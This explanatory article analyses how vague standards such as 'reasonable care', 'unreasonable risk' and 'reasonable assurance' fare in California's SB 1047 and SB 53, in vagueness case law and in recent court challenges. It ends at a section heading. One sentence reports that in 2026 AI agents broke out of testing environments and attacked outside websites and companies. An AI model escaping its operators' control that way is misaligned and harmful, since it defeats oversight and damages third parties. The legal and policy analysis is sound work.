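# Vagueness of reasonable-assurance and safety-case standards in AI safety legislation

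## What AI safety laws require developers to show

Since 2024, legislatures in several US states have passed bills on the largest harms that advanced artificial intelligence might cause: weapons that kill many people, cyberattacks on power grids and other infrastructure, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. The bills place duties on the companies that build the most capable models. Some duties are concrete, such as reporting a serious incident within 15 days. Others require a developer to take "reasonable care", to avoid releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk", or (in some drafts) to give "reasonable assurance" of safety. Lawyers call requirements of this second kind standards, as opposed to rules, such as speed limits, whose content the legislature fixes in advance. Critics object that the standards in AI bills are vague because two competent people who know every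 fact about a model can still disagree on whether it passes. Defenders reply that the technology changes too fast for fixed limits.

The duties fall on developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. Legislators usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them. Computing power is only a proxy for danger, but developers can calculate it before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be measured. In California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the threshold is 10^26 operations, and later rounds of training count toward the total. The model must also learn from a broad data set, produce general output and adapt to many different tasks. SB 53 directs a state department to review the definition every year and to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them,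 and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

### Why legislators want evidence before harm occurs

Accident law already lets injured people seek compensation from a careless company after a court traces their loss to it. After a catastrophe, the company might be unable to pay. SB 53 places its full set of duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the smallest property loss it treats as catastrophic is just over $1 billion. A company near the bottom of that revenue range would owe about two years' gross revenue for one such loss, and compensation cannot help people killed in an attack. Tracing the loss may also be hard. SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53, would have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that investigators could reliably attribute a model's actions, and the resulting harms, to that model.

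Lawmakers who regulate AI early have to act on limited evidence. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the International AI Safety Report on this dilemma. Precautions based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared, or make a remedy impossible if AI capabilities jump suddenly. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur," though he wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Since then, debate in California has largely been about what developers should have to show, and to whom, while the evidence remains limited.

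### Five duties, from lightest to heaviest

The lightest duty is to publish and follow a safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. SB 53 and similar laws use "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of very large harms. Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The developer has to describe how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous and what it does when a model crosses them, but it chooses the thresholds itself. The state can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, but can do little if the company writes an undemanding one and follows it.

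A duty of reasonable care adds an external standard, the care that a reasonable company would take in the circumstances. For example, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer, before release, to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against a critical harm, the bill's term for mass casualties and comparable disasters. The duty concerns the developer's conduct, so whether a disaster occurs does not by itself show whether the developer took reasonable care.

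Another kind of requirement bans the release of a model that is too dangerous, however much care the developer took. SB 1047 also barred developers from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Suppose a company runs every test and installs every safeguard that a careful competitor would, and the model can still guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The company could argue that it had met its duty of care, but it still could not release the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

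A duty to give reasonable assurance depends on what the developer can demonstrate. Such a clause might read, "The developer shall provide reasonable assurance that the model does not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute degree of justified confidence. Early drafts of SB 1047 used the phrase until the legislature replaced it with reasonable care in August 2024. The change matters most for models that nobody has tested properly. Because such a model may be harmless, its developer could at least argue that releasing it breaks no ban on dangerous models, but could not honestly give reasonable assurance about it.

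The heaviest duty is to submit a safety case that someone else must accept. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A clause imposing this duty might read, "The developer shall submit a safety case to the regulator and shall not release the model until the regulator accepts it." If the regulator is in doubt, the model stays off the market. Under a duty of care, by contrast, the model is usually on sale already and the state has to prove carelessness in court.

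Some proposals fall between a duty of care and a duty to win acceptance before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by US Senate negotiators that would combine a duty of care with a federal power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws. A power to block is less demanding than a duty to win acceptance if developers can release models until the government acts. Legislators also combine duties, as in SB 1047, which required a published protocol and reasonable care, and banned unreasonable risk.

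### From SB 1047 to the recommendations of 2026

SB 1047, a bill by California State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and versions of those models retrained for more than $10 million. Before training, the bill would have required the developer to secure the model against theft, make it possible to shut the model down fully, and write a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol". Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The bill would also have required a yearly outside audit from 2026, an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours.

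The state attorney general would have enforced the bill by suing for damages or a court order. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million. An earlier version would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee and enforce the rules, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The final text replaced it with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models that would approve regulations.

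The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, 2024. *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'* (Ghaffary, 2024) reported the vote that evening as 41 to 9. The Senate gave its final approval the next day. Wiener called the bill a "light-touch, commonsense measure" that wrote down commitments the large companies had already made. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such policy belonged at the federal level. Several prominent California Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it. After Wiener adopted several of its amendments, Anthropic, another leading developer, gave the bill cautious support, saying that the benefits "likely outweigh the costs".

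Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might prove equally dangerous, and that this could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored where a system operates, so a large model would face stringent standards even for trivial tasks. These objections concern which models the bill covered, which its drafters had defined numerically. He did not object to the words "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk" in his veto message.

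After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. SB 53 is a transparency law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. A second committee analysis from September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called this approach "very light-touch" and noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. It also noted that, to address opponents'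 concerns, legislators had removed an audit requirement that would have started in 2030 and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

SB 53 still contains evaluative terms. A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", and a false statement about risk does not violate the law if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". The phrase "due care" appears only in the legislature's opening findings, where it creates no duty.

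New York and Illinois followed with laws of their own. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's SB 53 in that it would have barred releases that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, in October 2026, describes all three states' enacted laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the most demanding bills across the states had made little progress, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does had become law.

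California then began to reconsider stricter rules. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked outside websites and companies, and on September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including some measures from the bill he had vetoed, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). He had already signed two laws that year on outside reviewers of AI, but neither required developers to use one. On November 18 the agencies proposed that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, with mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the summary in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). On December 7 legislators introduced two bills,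 AB 1 and SB 27, that carry out the recommendations and in some places go further, according to *RTFB* (2026) by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports both. AB 1 would rewrite SB 53. Both bills still need to pass the legislature and be signed by the governor, and their wording could change before then.

### Four questions for any safety standard

Whoever drafts such a duty has four things to decide, or to leave for someone else to decide later.

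1. **Which harm?** The drafter can list outcomes and attach figures for deaths or dollars, or can use a general word such as "catastrophe".
2. **How likely?** Almost any capable model has some chance of contributing to a disaster, so there must be a level of probability at which the developer has to act.
3. **How sure must one be?** This is separate from likelihood. Two developers may each put the chance of disaster at one in a million, one after a year of testing and the other after an afternoon. The estimates match, and only one deserves much confidence.
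4. **Who judges, and when?** The developer, an auditor, a regulator and a court are all candidates, and each can judge before training, before release or after an accident.

SB 1047 defined critical harm fairly precisely. It listed kinds of harm and gave a damage figure of $500 million for cyberattacks and for crimes by loosely supervised models. However, it gave no number for "mass casualties", and the list ended with a catch-all for other grave harms "of comparable severity".

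The text did not give a probability for "unreasonable risk" or a formula for weighing a model's dangers against its benefits. A developer who believed that a model had a one in 10,000 chance of enabling a critical harm each year could not have told from the text whether releasing it was lawful.

The bill left the third question nearly as open. The developer had to take "reasonable care to evaluate" the risk in its testing procedure. A court could weigh four considerations, including how the developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors, but the bill described all four as "relevant but not conclusive". The drafters did require each protocol to state its requirements objectively enough for a third party to check compliance. An auditor could therefore have established with some certainty whether a company had followed its protocol, but whether the protocol required enough evidence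 was a matter of judgment.

Under the bill, the developer would have assessed the risk first, before training a model and again before releasing it. An auditor would have reviewed the developer's compliance once a year, and the attorney general and a court would have become involved if the state sued. No official had to approve a release, so the first binding interpretation of "unreasonable risk" would have come from a lawsuit, quite possibly long after the developer needed it.

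## What makes a legal standard vague

A word is vague when it has borderline cases, which it neither clearly covers nor clearly leaves out. A man of two metres is clearly tall, but people can disagree about whether a man of 1.78 metres is tall even when they know his exact height. In debates over legislation, people use "vague" more loosely, for almost any law they find hard to apply. This looser use conflates several problems that need different remedies. A court applying a law like SB 1047 might have had to decide whether a "model poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties", a claim that raises all of these problems.

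### One sentence, four problems

The sentence has two vague terms, "mass casualties" and "unreasonable". Ten thousand deaths are mass casualties and two are not, but competent speakers will differ over 15, and no single extra death marks the boundary. "Unreasonable" is harder to apply because it depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and what it would cost to reduce the risk. If one model has a tiny chance of killing a million people and another has a much larger chance of killing 60, two people could accept every figure and still disagree about which release is unreasonable.

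It is also ambiguous, in that some of its words have two distinct meanings. "Casualties" can mean the dead alone or the dead and injured together. A model that could help someone blind 400 people without killing any poses a risk of mass casualties only in the second sense. "Poses" can refer to all the harm someone might do with the model or only to the harm they could not have done without it. A drafter can remove an ambiguity by stating which meaning applies. SB 53, for example, counts deaths and serious injuries together.

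A term's generality is how much it covers. "Mass casualties" covers harm from a nerve agent, an engineered virus or a winter power failure. This breadth may make the law burdensome to obey, but it does not make the law unclear. A ban on releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be very general and quite precise.

The remaining problem is ignorance of the facts. Suppose the legislature replaced the sentence with a numerical limit, such as "A developer shall not release a model if the chance that it will cause more than 50 deaths in a year exceeds one in 10,000." This would remove most of the vagueness but would hardly help a developer with a new model, because nobody can reliably measure that chance. Too few AI disasters have occurred to calculate a rate, and laboratory tests show only how the model responded to the inputs testers thought to try.

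A legal standard is vague in the strict sense if people who knew everything about a model could still disagree about whether it met the standard. For example, two engineers might both know that the chance of disaster was exactly one in 10,000, yet differ over whether that was too much for a model that also speeds up medical research. Much of the complaint about AI safety standards comes instead from uncertainty about the facts. One engineer may think a model's safeguards will stop a novice from making a weapon, while another thinks someone will find a way around them. They would agree if they knew everything about the model, so the statute's wording isn't causing their dispute. Better definitions would not help, but better tests would, and so would a clear decision about who bears the burden of proof when tests are inconclusive.

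### How vague law can guide conduct

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that no drafter can remove vagueness altogether. His example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers an ordinary car but leaves doubt about a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of language "open texture". A term that seems precise can become uncertain when a case arises that its drafters never imagined. He argued that this happens because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have not decided what they want in the unforeseen cases.

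Even the computing thresholds in AI laws have open texture. For example, a developer might use a large model to write the training data for a smaller one. A drafter who had not heard of this technique would have had no reason to specify whether the computing power used to write the data counts toward the smaller model's total.

Timothy Endicott, a legal philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Vagueness in Law* (2000) that people can often follow vague law and that it is compatible with the rule of law. Jeremy Waldron of New York University explained how people can follow it in his essay *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011). A driver who must stay under 55 miles an hour only has to watch the speedometer, while one who must keep to a reasonable speed has to notice the rain, the traffic and the state of the road, and slow down accordingly. On Waldron's account, the law guides both drivers,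 but it guides the second through the driver's own judgment. The second driver cannot predict exactly what speed a court would find unreasonable, but this is mainly a problem for someone who wants to drive close to that speed.

The Montana Supreme Court, however, struck down the state's "reasonable and proper" speed law as too vague in 1998. A man had been ticketed at 85 miles an hour, and the state could not say what speed would have been lawful. Drivers at least share decades of experience of what is safe on a given road. AI developers know many of the considerations that matter, such as whether a model helps novices make weapons, but they have little shared experience of how to weigh them. Waldron's argument is therefore weaker for AI than for driving, but it should get stronger as the industry's practices settle.

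### The American test

In the United States, courts can refuse to enforce a law that is too unclear. Judges derive this doctrine, called void for vagueness, from the constitutional guarantee of due process. *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2026), a federal appeals decision on children's privacy, describes two defects, either of which makes a law void for vagueness. The law may deny people of ordinary intelligence "a reasonable opportunity to understand what conduct it prohibits", or it may authorize or encourage arbitrary enforcement, for example by giving an official so little direction that he can choose whom to punish.

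In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a law is vague if it is unclear what the prosecution has to prove, but not merely because that fact is hard to prove. A developer who complained only that its model's risk was hard to measure would therefore have a poor vagueness claim, even if the complaint was a sound criticism of policy.

Nor is it enough that a law turns on a matter of degree. *Nash v. United States* (1913) concerned turpentine and rosin traders whom prosecutors had charged under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Two years earlier the Supreme Court had read the act to forbid only unreasonable restraints of trade, and the traders argued that no one could go to prison under so uncertain a test. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected the argument. The law, he wrote, is full of cases in which a man's fate depends on his judging "some matter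 of degree" as a jury will later judge it. (The Court reversed the convictions anyway, because of errors in the jury instructions.)

In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than "the current rate of per diem wages in the locality". Wages for the same work varied, so there was no single current rate, and "locality" could mean a town, a county or some other area. The Court held that people of common intelligence would have to guess at the law's meaning. It said the laws it had upheld used terms with either a technical meaning familiar to the people they governed or a settled meaning in the common law, the body of law that judges build up case by case. This distinction matters for AI legislation because some of its terms have a long legal history and others have almost none.

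*Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952) is the case whose facts are closest to AI safety. A federal regulation required drivers carrying explosives or flammable liquids to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". Prosecutors charged a trucking company after its cargo of carbon disulfide exploded in the Holland Tunnel. A divided Supreme Court upheld the regulation. The offence required knowledge, so the government would have to prove that a safer practicable route existed and that the company knew of it or had deliberately failed to look. The Court also held that it was not unfair for a business that goes "perilously close" to forbidden conduct to bear the risk of crossing the line. A rough equivalent in AI would be a developer that knew of a practicable safeguard and released its model without it.

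Developers who wanted to challenge an AI standard would rely instead on *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Under a federal sentencing law, a person convicted of illegally possessing a gun faced at least 15 years in prison if he had three earlier convictions for violent felonies, which included any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The Supreme Court held this clause void for vagueness. Judges had to ignore what the defendant had done and imagine an ordinary instance of the crime. They then had to estimate its risk and decide whether that risk was serious enough, with no clear guidance on either step. But the Court said it did not doubt that laws applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct are constitutional.

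"Unreasonable risk" in an AI bill also leaves open how large the risk is and how much risk is too much. The state would answer that a judge assesses one actual model, with its test results and safeguards, rather than an imagined typical one. That seems the better reading of *Johnson*. But the developer's reply is partly persuasive, because the risk of a newly released model comes from what millions of people might later do with it, and a judge would have to imagine much of that.

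### Why some laws get gentler review

Judges apply the vagueness test more strictly to some laws than to others. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld an ordinance against willfully making noise that disturbs a school in session. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language" and read the ordinance narrowly, as covering only actual or imminent disruption. A court can often save a vague law by adopting a narrower meaning that its words allow.

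*Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) is the usual authority on how strictly courts should review a law for vagueness. An Illinois village required shops to get a license before selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop sued before anyone had enforced the ordinance against it, and lost. The Court said economic regulation should get more lenient review because it tends to cover a narrow subject, businesses can be expected to read the law and plan ahead, and a business in doubt can often ask the agency what the law means. It was also more lenient toward laws with civil penalties, which are less severe than criminal ones.

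A knowledge requirement also helps, because it protects people who break a law without realizing it. Under *Boyce*, a trucker who had looked for a safer route and found none would have had a defence.

Courts review laws that affect speech more strictly for vagueness, because people who are unsure where the line is will avoid saying lawful things. AI safety laws are mostly civil regulation of large companies with legal departments, so their review falls near the lenient end. But SB 53 also requires developers to publish documents about risk, and a developer may argue that releasing a model, or the model's answers, is protected speech. If a court agreed, it would review the same wording more strictly.

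A company can challenge a law as vague on its face, before any enforcement, or as applied to the company's own conduct. In *Hoffman Estates* the Court required a business making a facial challenge to show that the ordinance was vague in all its applications. The Court loosened that requirement in *Johnson* when it struck down the sentencing clause even though some crimes plainly fell within it. It is still generally harder to win a facial challenge than to show that a law gave no warning in one particular case.

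### Legal certainty in the European Union

European Union law addresses similar questions through the principle of legal certainty. The EU's Court of Justice requires rules that impose burdens to be clear and precise, so that the people subject to them can predict how they will apply. For penalties, it draws on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that applies the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), that court held that a person must be able to foresee the consequences of an action to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances, if necessary with legal advice. It also accepted that many laws are inevitably vague and that courts work out their meaning in practice.

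Courts are less sympathetic when professionals complain that a law is vague. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of unlawfully selling medicinal products argued that the legal definition of such products was unclear. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against him, partly because people in business can be expected to take special care in assessing the risks of what they do.

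The Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to a duty of care in *Intertanko* (2008). Shipping organizations objected to a directive that required member states to penalize pollution caused by "serious negligence", which it did not define. The Court upheld the directive. Negligence was a familiar idea in the member states' legal systems, and the judges themselves defined the phrase as a clear breach of a duty of care that the person could and should have met, given his knowledge, abilities and situation.

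A frontier developer would find it hard to win a legal-certainty challenge after *Intertanko*. The developer is a professional with access to legal advice, and the Court of Justice prefers interpreting an unclear provision to annulling it. National courts can also refer questions about the meaning of EU law to that court during a case, which gives them a route to an authoritative answer that American trial judges lack.

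### Challenges to technology laws in 2025 and 2026

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 looked likely to produce the first ruling on "reasonable care" in an AI statute. It required developers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful discrimination that results from the use of an AI system in areas such as hiring and lending. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" as "undefined and uncertain", but in only one sentence of the vagueness claim. xAI argued at more length about other terms, asking, for example, how far back "historical discrimination" reaches and how many consumer reports make a report of discrimination "credible".

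xAI also objected that the state attorney general would both write the regulations and enforce them, which it said invited arbitrary enforcement. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a way to get answers from an agency counts in a law's favour, so this part of the argument could have worked against the company. No judge decided it. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side, and on April 27 a magistrate judge approved an agreed pause in enforcement, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

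The legislature then replaced the act before it could take effect. The new law starts on January 1, 2027, and drops the duty of reasonable care (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) listed that duty among the "vague standards" that legislators had removed. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that supported the original act's protections, counted it among the law's "important safety and testing requirements". The Colorado case has very little value as a precedent on vagueness, because the pause also covers the replacement law and the docket showed no ruling on any of xAI's constitutional claims by mid-November.

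The most instructive ruling concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which barred online businesses from using a child's personal information in a way they knew, or had "reason to know", was "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. The act also restricted profiling and some other uses of data unless, among other exceptions, a business could show a compelling reason that the practice was in "the best interests of children". Penalties ran up to $7,500 per child. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged the act. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked it before trial in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

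On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld part of that order. Smith, writing for a three-judge panel, held that NetChoice was likely to succeed in showing that four restrictions on data use and a ban on manipulative "dark patterns" in app design were too vague. The state had offered easy examples of material detriment, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser, but the court was more concerned that the act gave no guidance on lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. Because the text referred to harm to "a child", a business with millions of young users might be liable for one child's reaction.

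California argued that "best interests" had a settled meaning in family law. Smith replied that a judge in a custody case applies the phrase to one child, with a detailed factual record. The act instead required a business to decide in advance what was best for every child who might use its service. The knowledge requirement did not cure the vagueness, because a business cannot know that it is causing material detriment if nobody can say what that means.

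Under this reasoning, a phrase with a long history in one area of law may lose its meaning when a legislature moves it to another, particularly if courts have always applied it to individual cases after the fact and a company must now apply it to a whole population in advance. Drafters of AI laws face this risk because a developer deciding whether to release a model is in much the same position as that company. However, AI safety bills usually list the harms they cover and often attach figures to them, whereas "material detriment" left open which harms counted at all.

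The same act required businesses either to estimate the ages of their young users with "a reasonable level of certainty", which depended on the risks of their data practices, or to give every user the protections meant for children. This is the closest wording in the recent cases to a duty of reasonable assurance, and the trial judge found that the vagueness challenge to it was unlikely to succeed. The appeals court did not rule on vagueness. It lifted the injunction against the provision because NetChoice had not built the record it needed for its free-speech challenge.

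The ruling was preliminary and left the legislature free to amend the act. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* argues that California could delete the vague phrases and keep the substance of the restrictions, and that newer children's codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already avoid those phrases.

xAI had less success against California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI complained that the statute did not define "dataset", but the judge noted that the company had used the word throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. It also complained that the statute's list of required topics was not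 exhaustive. He answered that such a list can still give fair warning.

In an order quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the court criticized xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals". A developer arguing that a term is vague will probably do better to identify a real decision the term leaves it unable to make than to list hypothetical ones. xAI appealed, and by July the case had reached the Ninth Circuit, where Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief supporting California.

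YouTube made a vagueness claim against the default settings in another California law, which limits personalized feeds for minors. One of these settings caps a child's time on such feeds at an hour a day unless a parent changes it. In August, Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to block the provisions that YouTube, Meta and TikTok had challenged.

### How a court would probably treat the main AI terms

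None of these rulings concerned a law on catastrophic AI harm, so the predictions that follow are inferences. They assume an American court, a large corporate defendant and civil penalties. All of them would be less certain if the penalties were criminal.

"Reasonable care" would almost certainly survive a facial challenge. Judges and juries have long used it to decide negligence cases, so it has the settled common-law meaning that *Connally* treated as sufficient. A developer might have a stronger challenge in an individual case, for example if the state sought penalties for omitting a test that nobody in the industry had thought of at the time.

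"Unreasonable risk" would probably also survive a vagueness challenge, though this is less certain. The best argument for it is the passage in *Johnson* that accepts qualitative standards of risk when they apply to real conduct. A court would be more likely to uphold the standard if the statute listed the factors to weigh, or if an agency could answer developers' questions before release. A bare ban gives developers much less warning, because they would first see it interpreted in a lawsuit.

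It is harder to predict whether a court would find "reasonable assurance" vague. The trial judge's view of "a reasonable level of certainty" supports the phrase, but it comes from one ruling on age estimation, where a business had a safe alternative. "Reasonable assurance" comes from fields such as auditing, and California's failure with "best interests" suggests that a state would have to show that its meaning in those fields carries over to AI models, or define the phrase in the statute.

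Whether "acceptable risk" is vague depends largely on who sets the criteria. A developer that sets them in its own safety framework, as under SB 53, can hardly claim it had no notice of what they meant. If a statute let a regulator decide what risk was acceptable without any criteria, a developer could argue that the statute invited arbitrary enforcement.

"Catastrophic risk" is probably the least open of these terms to a vagueness challenge when the statute defines it by a number of casualties or dollars. Disputes would be more likely over the surrounding words, such as "foreseeable and material" in SB 53 or harms "of comparable severity" in SB 1047. A court could read "of comparable severity" narrowly, as *Grayned* allows, by comparing a new harm with those the statute lists.

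A duty to submit a safety case would probably survive a vagueness challenge if a regulator had to review the document before release, because the developer would learn of any defect before it faced a penalty. The regulator would still need published criteria, or the developer could complain of arbitrary enforcement. A law that let the state impose penalties after release for an "inadequate" safety case, without defining adequacy, would be the most vulnerable to such a challenge, because the term "safety case" has little history in American law for a court to draw on.

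## Reasonable assurance

A duty to give reasonable assurance sets how confident a developer must be and what it must be confident of. The phrase "reasonable assurance" covers only the degree of confidence, and the condition attached to it can make the duty easy or nearly impossible to meet. For example, a developer can be fairly sure that a new model is weaker than one already on the market, but can hardly be sure that no expert will ever adapt it for making weapons. California legislators changed both the required confidence and the condition in SB 1047 during the first half of 2024, so some objections to the February version no longer applied by July.

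### The drafts of SB 1047

Wiener introduced the bill in the California Legislature on February 7, 2024, as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Before training a model large enough for the bill to cover, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or "may come close to possessing" one, allowing for "a reasonable margin for safety" and for changes others might make to the model after training. A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to cause one of the bill's critical harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without such a model. The capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out.

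A developer that made the determination would have been exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Without it, a developer could still train the model if no unreasonable risk remained, but first had to take security and shutdown precautions and write a safety and security protocol. The February text used "reasonable assurance" only for this protocol, which had to give reasonable assurance that a developer who followed it would either not build a model with a hazardous capability or have safeguards good enough to prevent critical harms.

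The text defined neither "reasonably exclude" nor "reasonable assurance", and did not specify whether one was stricter than the other. It also did not give the size of the safety margin or explain how to determine what counted as too close to a hazardous capability.

As a shortcut, SB 1047 would have let a developer make the determination by showing that its model would perform worse on all the relevant benchmarks than a model already covered by a determination, or than a smaller model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that only developers of the most powerful models would then have needed to make the determination without such a comparison.

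By April 16 the bill had become the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Legislators had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, so that a developer "may" rather than "shall" decide whether a model qualified. They kept the words "reasonably exclude the possibility". Under the April draft, a mistaken claim to the exemption was unreasonable if the mistake came from overlooking a reasonably foreseeable risk or weakness in testing. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or one of several official and expert bodies, had already identified it. This made the test fairly usable, because developers mainly had to rule out dangers already known in the field.

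The March version of the bill gave some protection to developers who wrongly claimed a safety determination in good faith, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). A developer would still be in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the bill's other requirements.

On June 5 Wiener amended the central wording of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) to require a developer claiming the exemption to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes the amendments as a response to industry groups. The June draft also contained the bill's only definition of the phrase,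 under which reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

A developer could tell from this definition that 100 percent confidence was unnecessary, but not whether 95, 80 or 60 percent would be enough. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, correctly objected in an August letter to Wiener that "short of 'certainty,'" the bill gave no guidance on what "reasonable assurance" meant.

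Two weeks after the June 5 draft, a committee proposed abolishing the exemption. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) called it confusing to require developers to assess a model before it existed. The analysis quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which said the bill put developers in "a perpetual catch-22" because they could not know whether a model qualified until they had trained and tested it, and could not train it until they knew. The Chamber concluded that the bill stopped developers from training frontier models altogether. This overstated the problem, since developers could train a model without the exemption by meeting the bill's other requirements. The Chamber's objection was valid for the most capable model in the world, which could not be compared with a stronger exempt model because none existed.

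The amended bill required every developer's protocol to give reasonable assurance that a developer who followed it would not produce a model "that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". Foley (2024), a law firm's summary from July, lists this among the duties before training. The protocol also had to identify specific tests and test results that would be sufficient to give that assurance.

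The new condition was easier to meet in one important respect, because safeguards reduce risk even when they leave a hazardous capability in place. For example, the developer of a model with enough virology knowledge to help a terrorist might offer it only to vetted laboratories, behind effective filters. That developer might well have been able to give reasonable assurance that the model posed no unreasonable risk, though it could not have given reasonable assurance that the model lacked a hazardous capability.

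But the test also became less definite. When legislators removed the exemption, they also removed the explanation of which risks were foreseeable and the protection for good-faith errors. A developer now had to be reasonably sure that a risk was not unreasonable, and the bill did not specify how sure the developer had to be or how much risk was unreasonable. The Frontier Model Division was to issue guidance and propose jury instructions, but a developer reading the bill in July could not know what these would contain. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, regretted the loss of the exemption, which he thought had done "an excellent job" of sparing harmless models. In August legislators replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care.

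### What the phrase means in auditing

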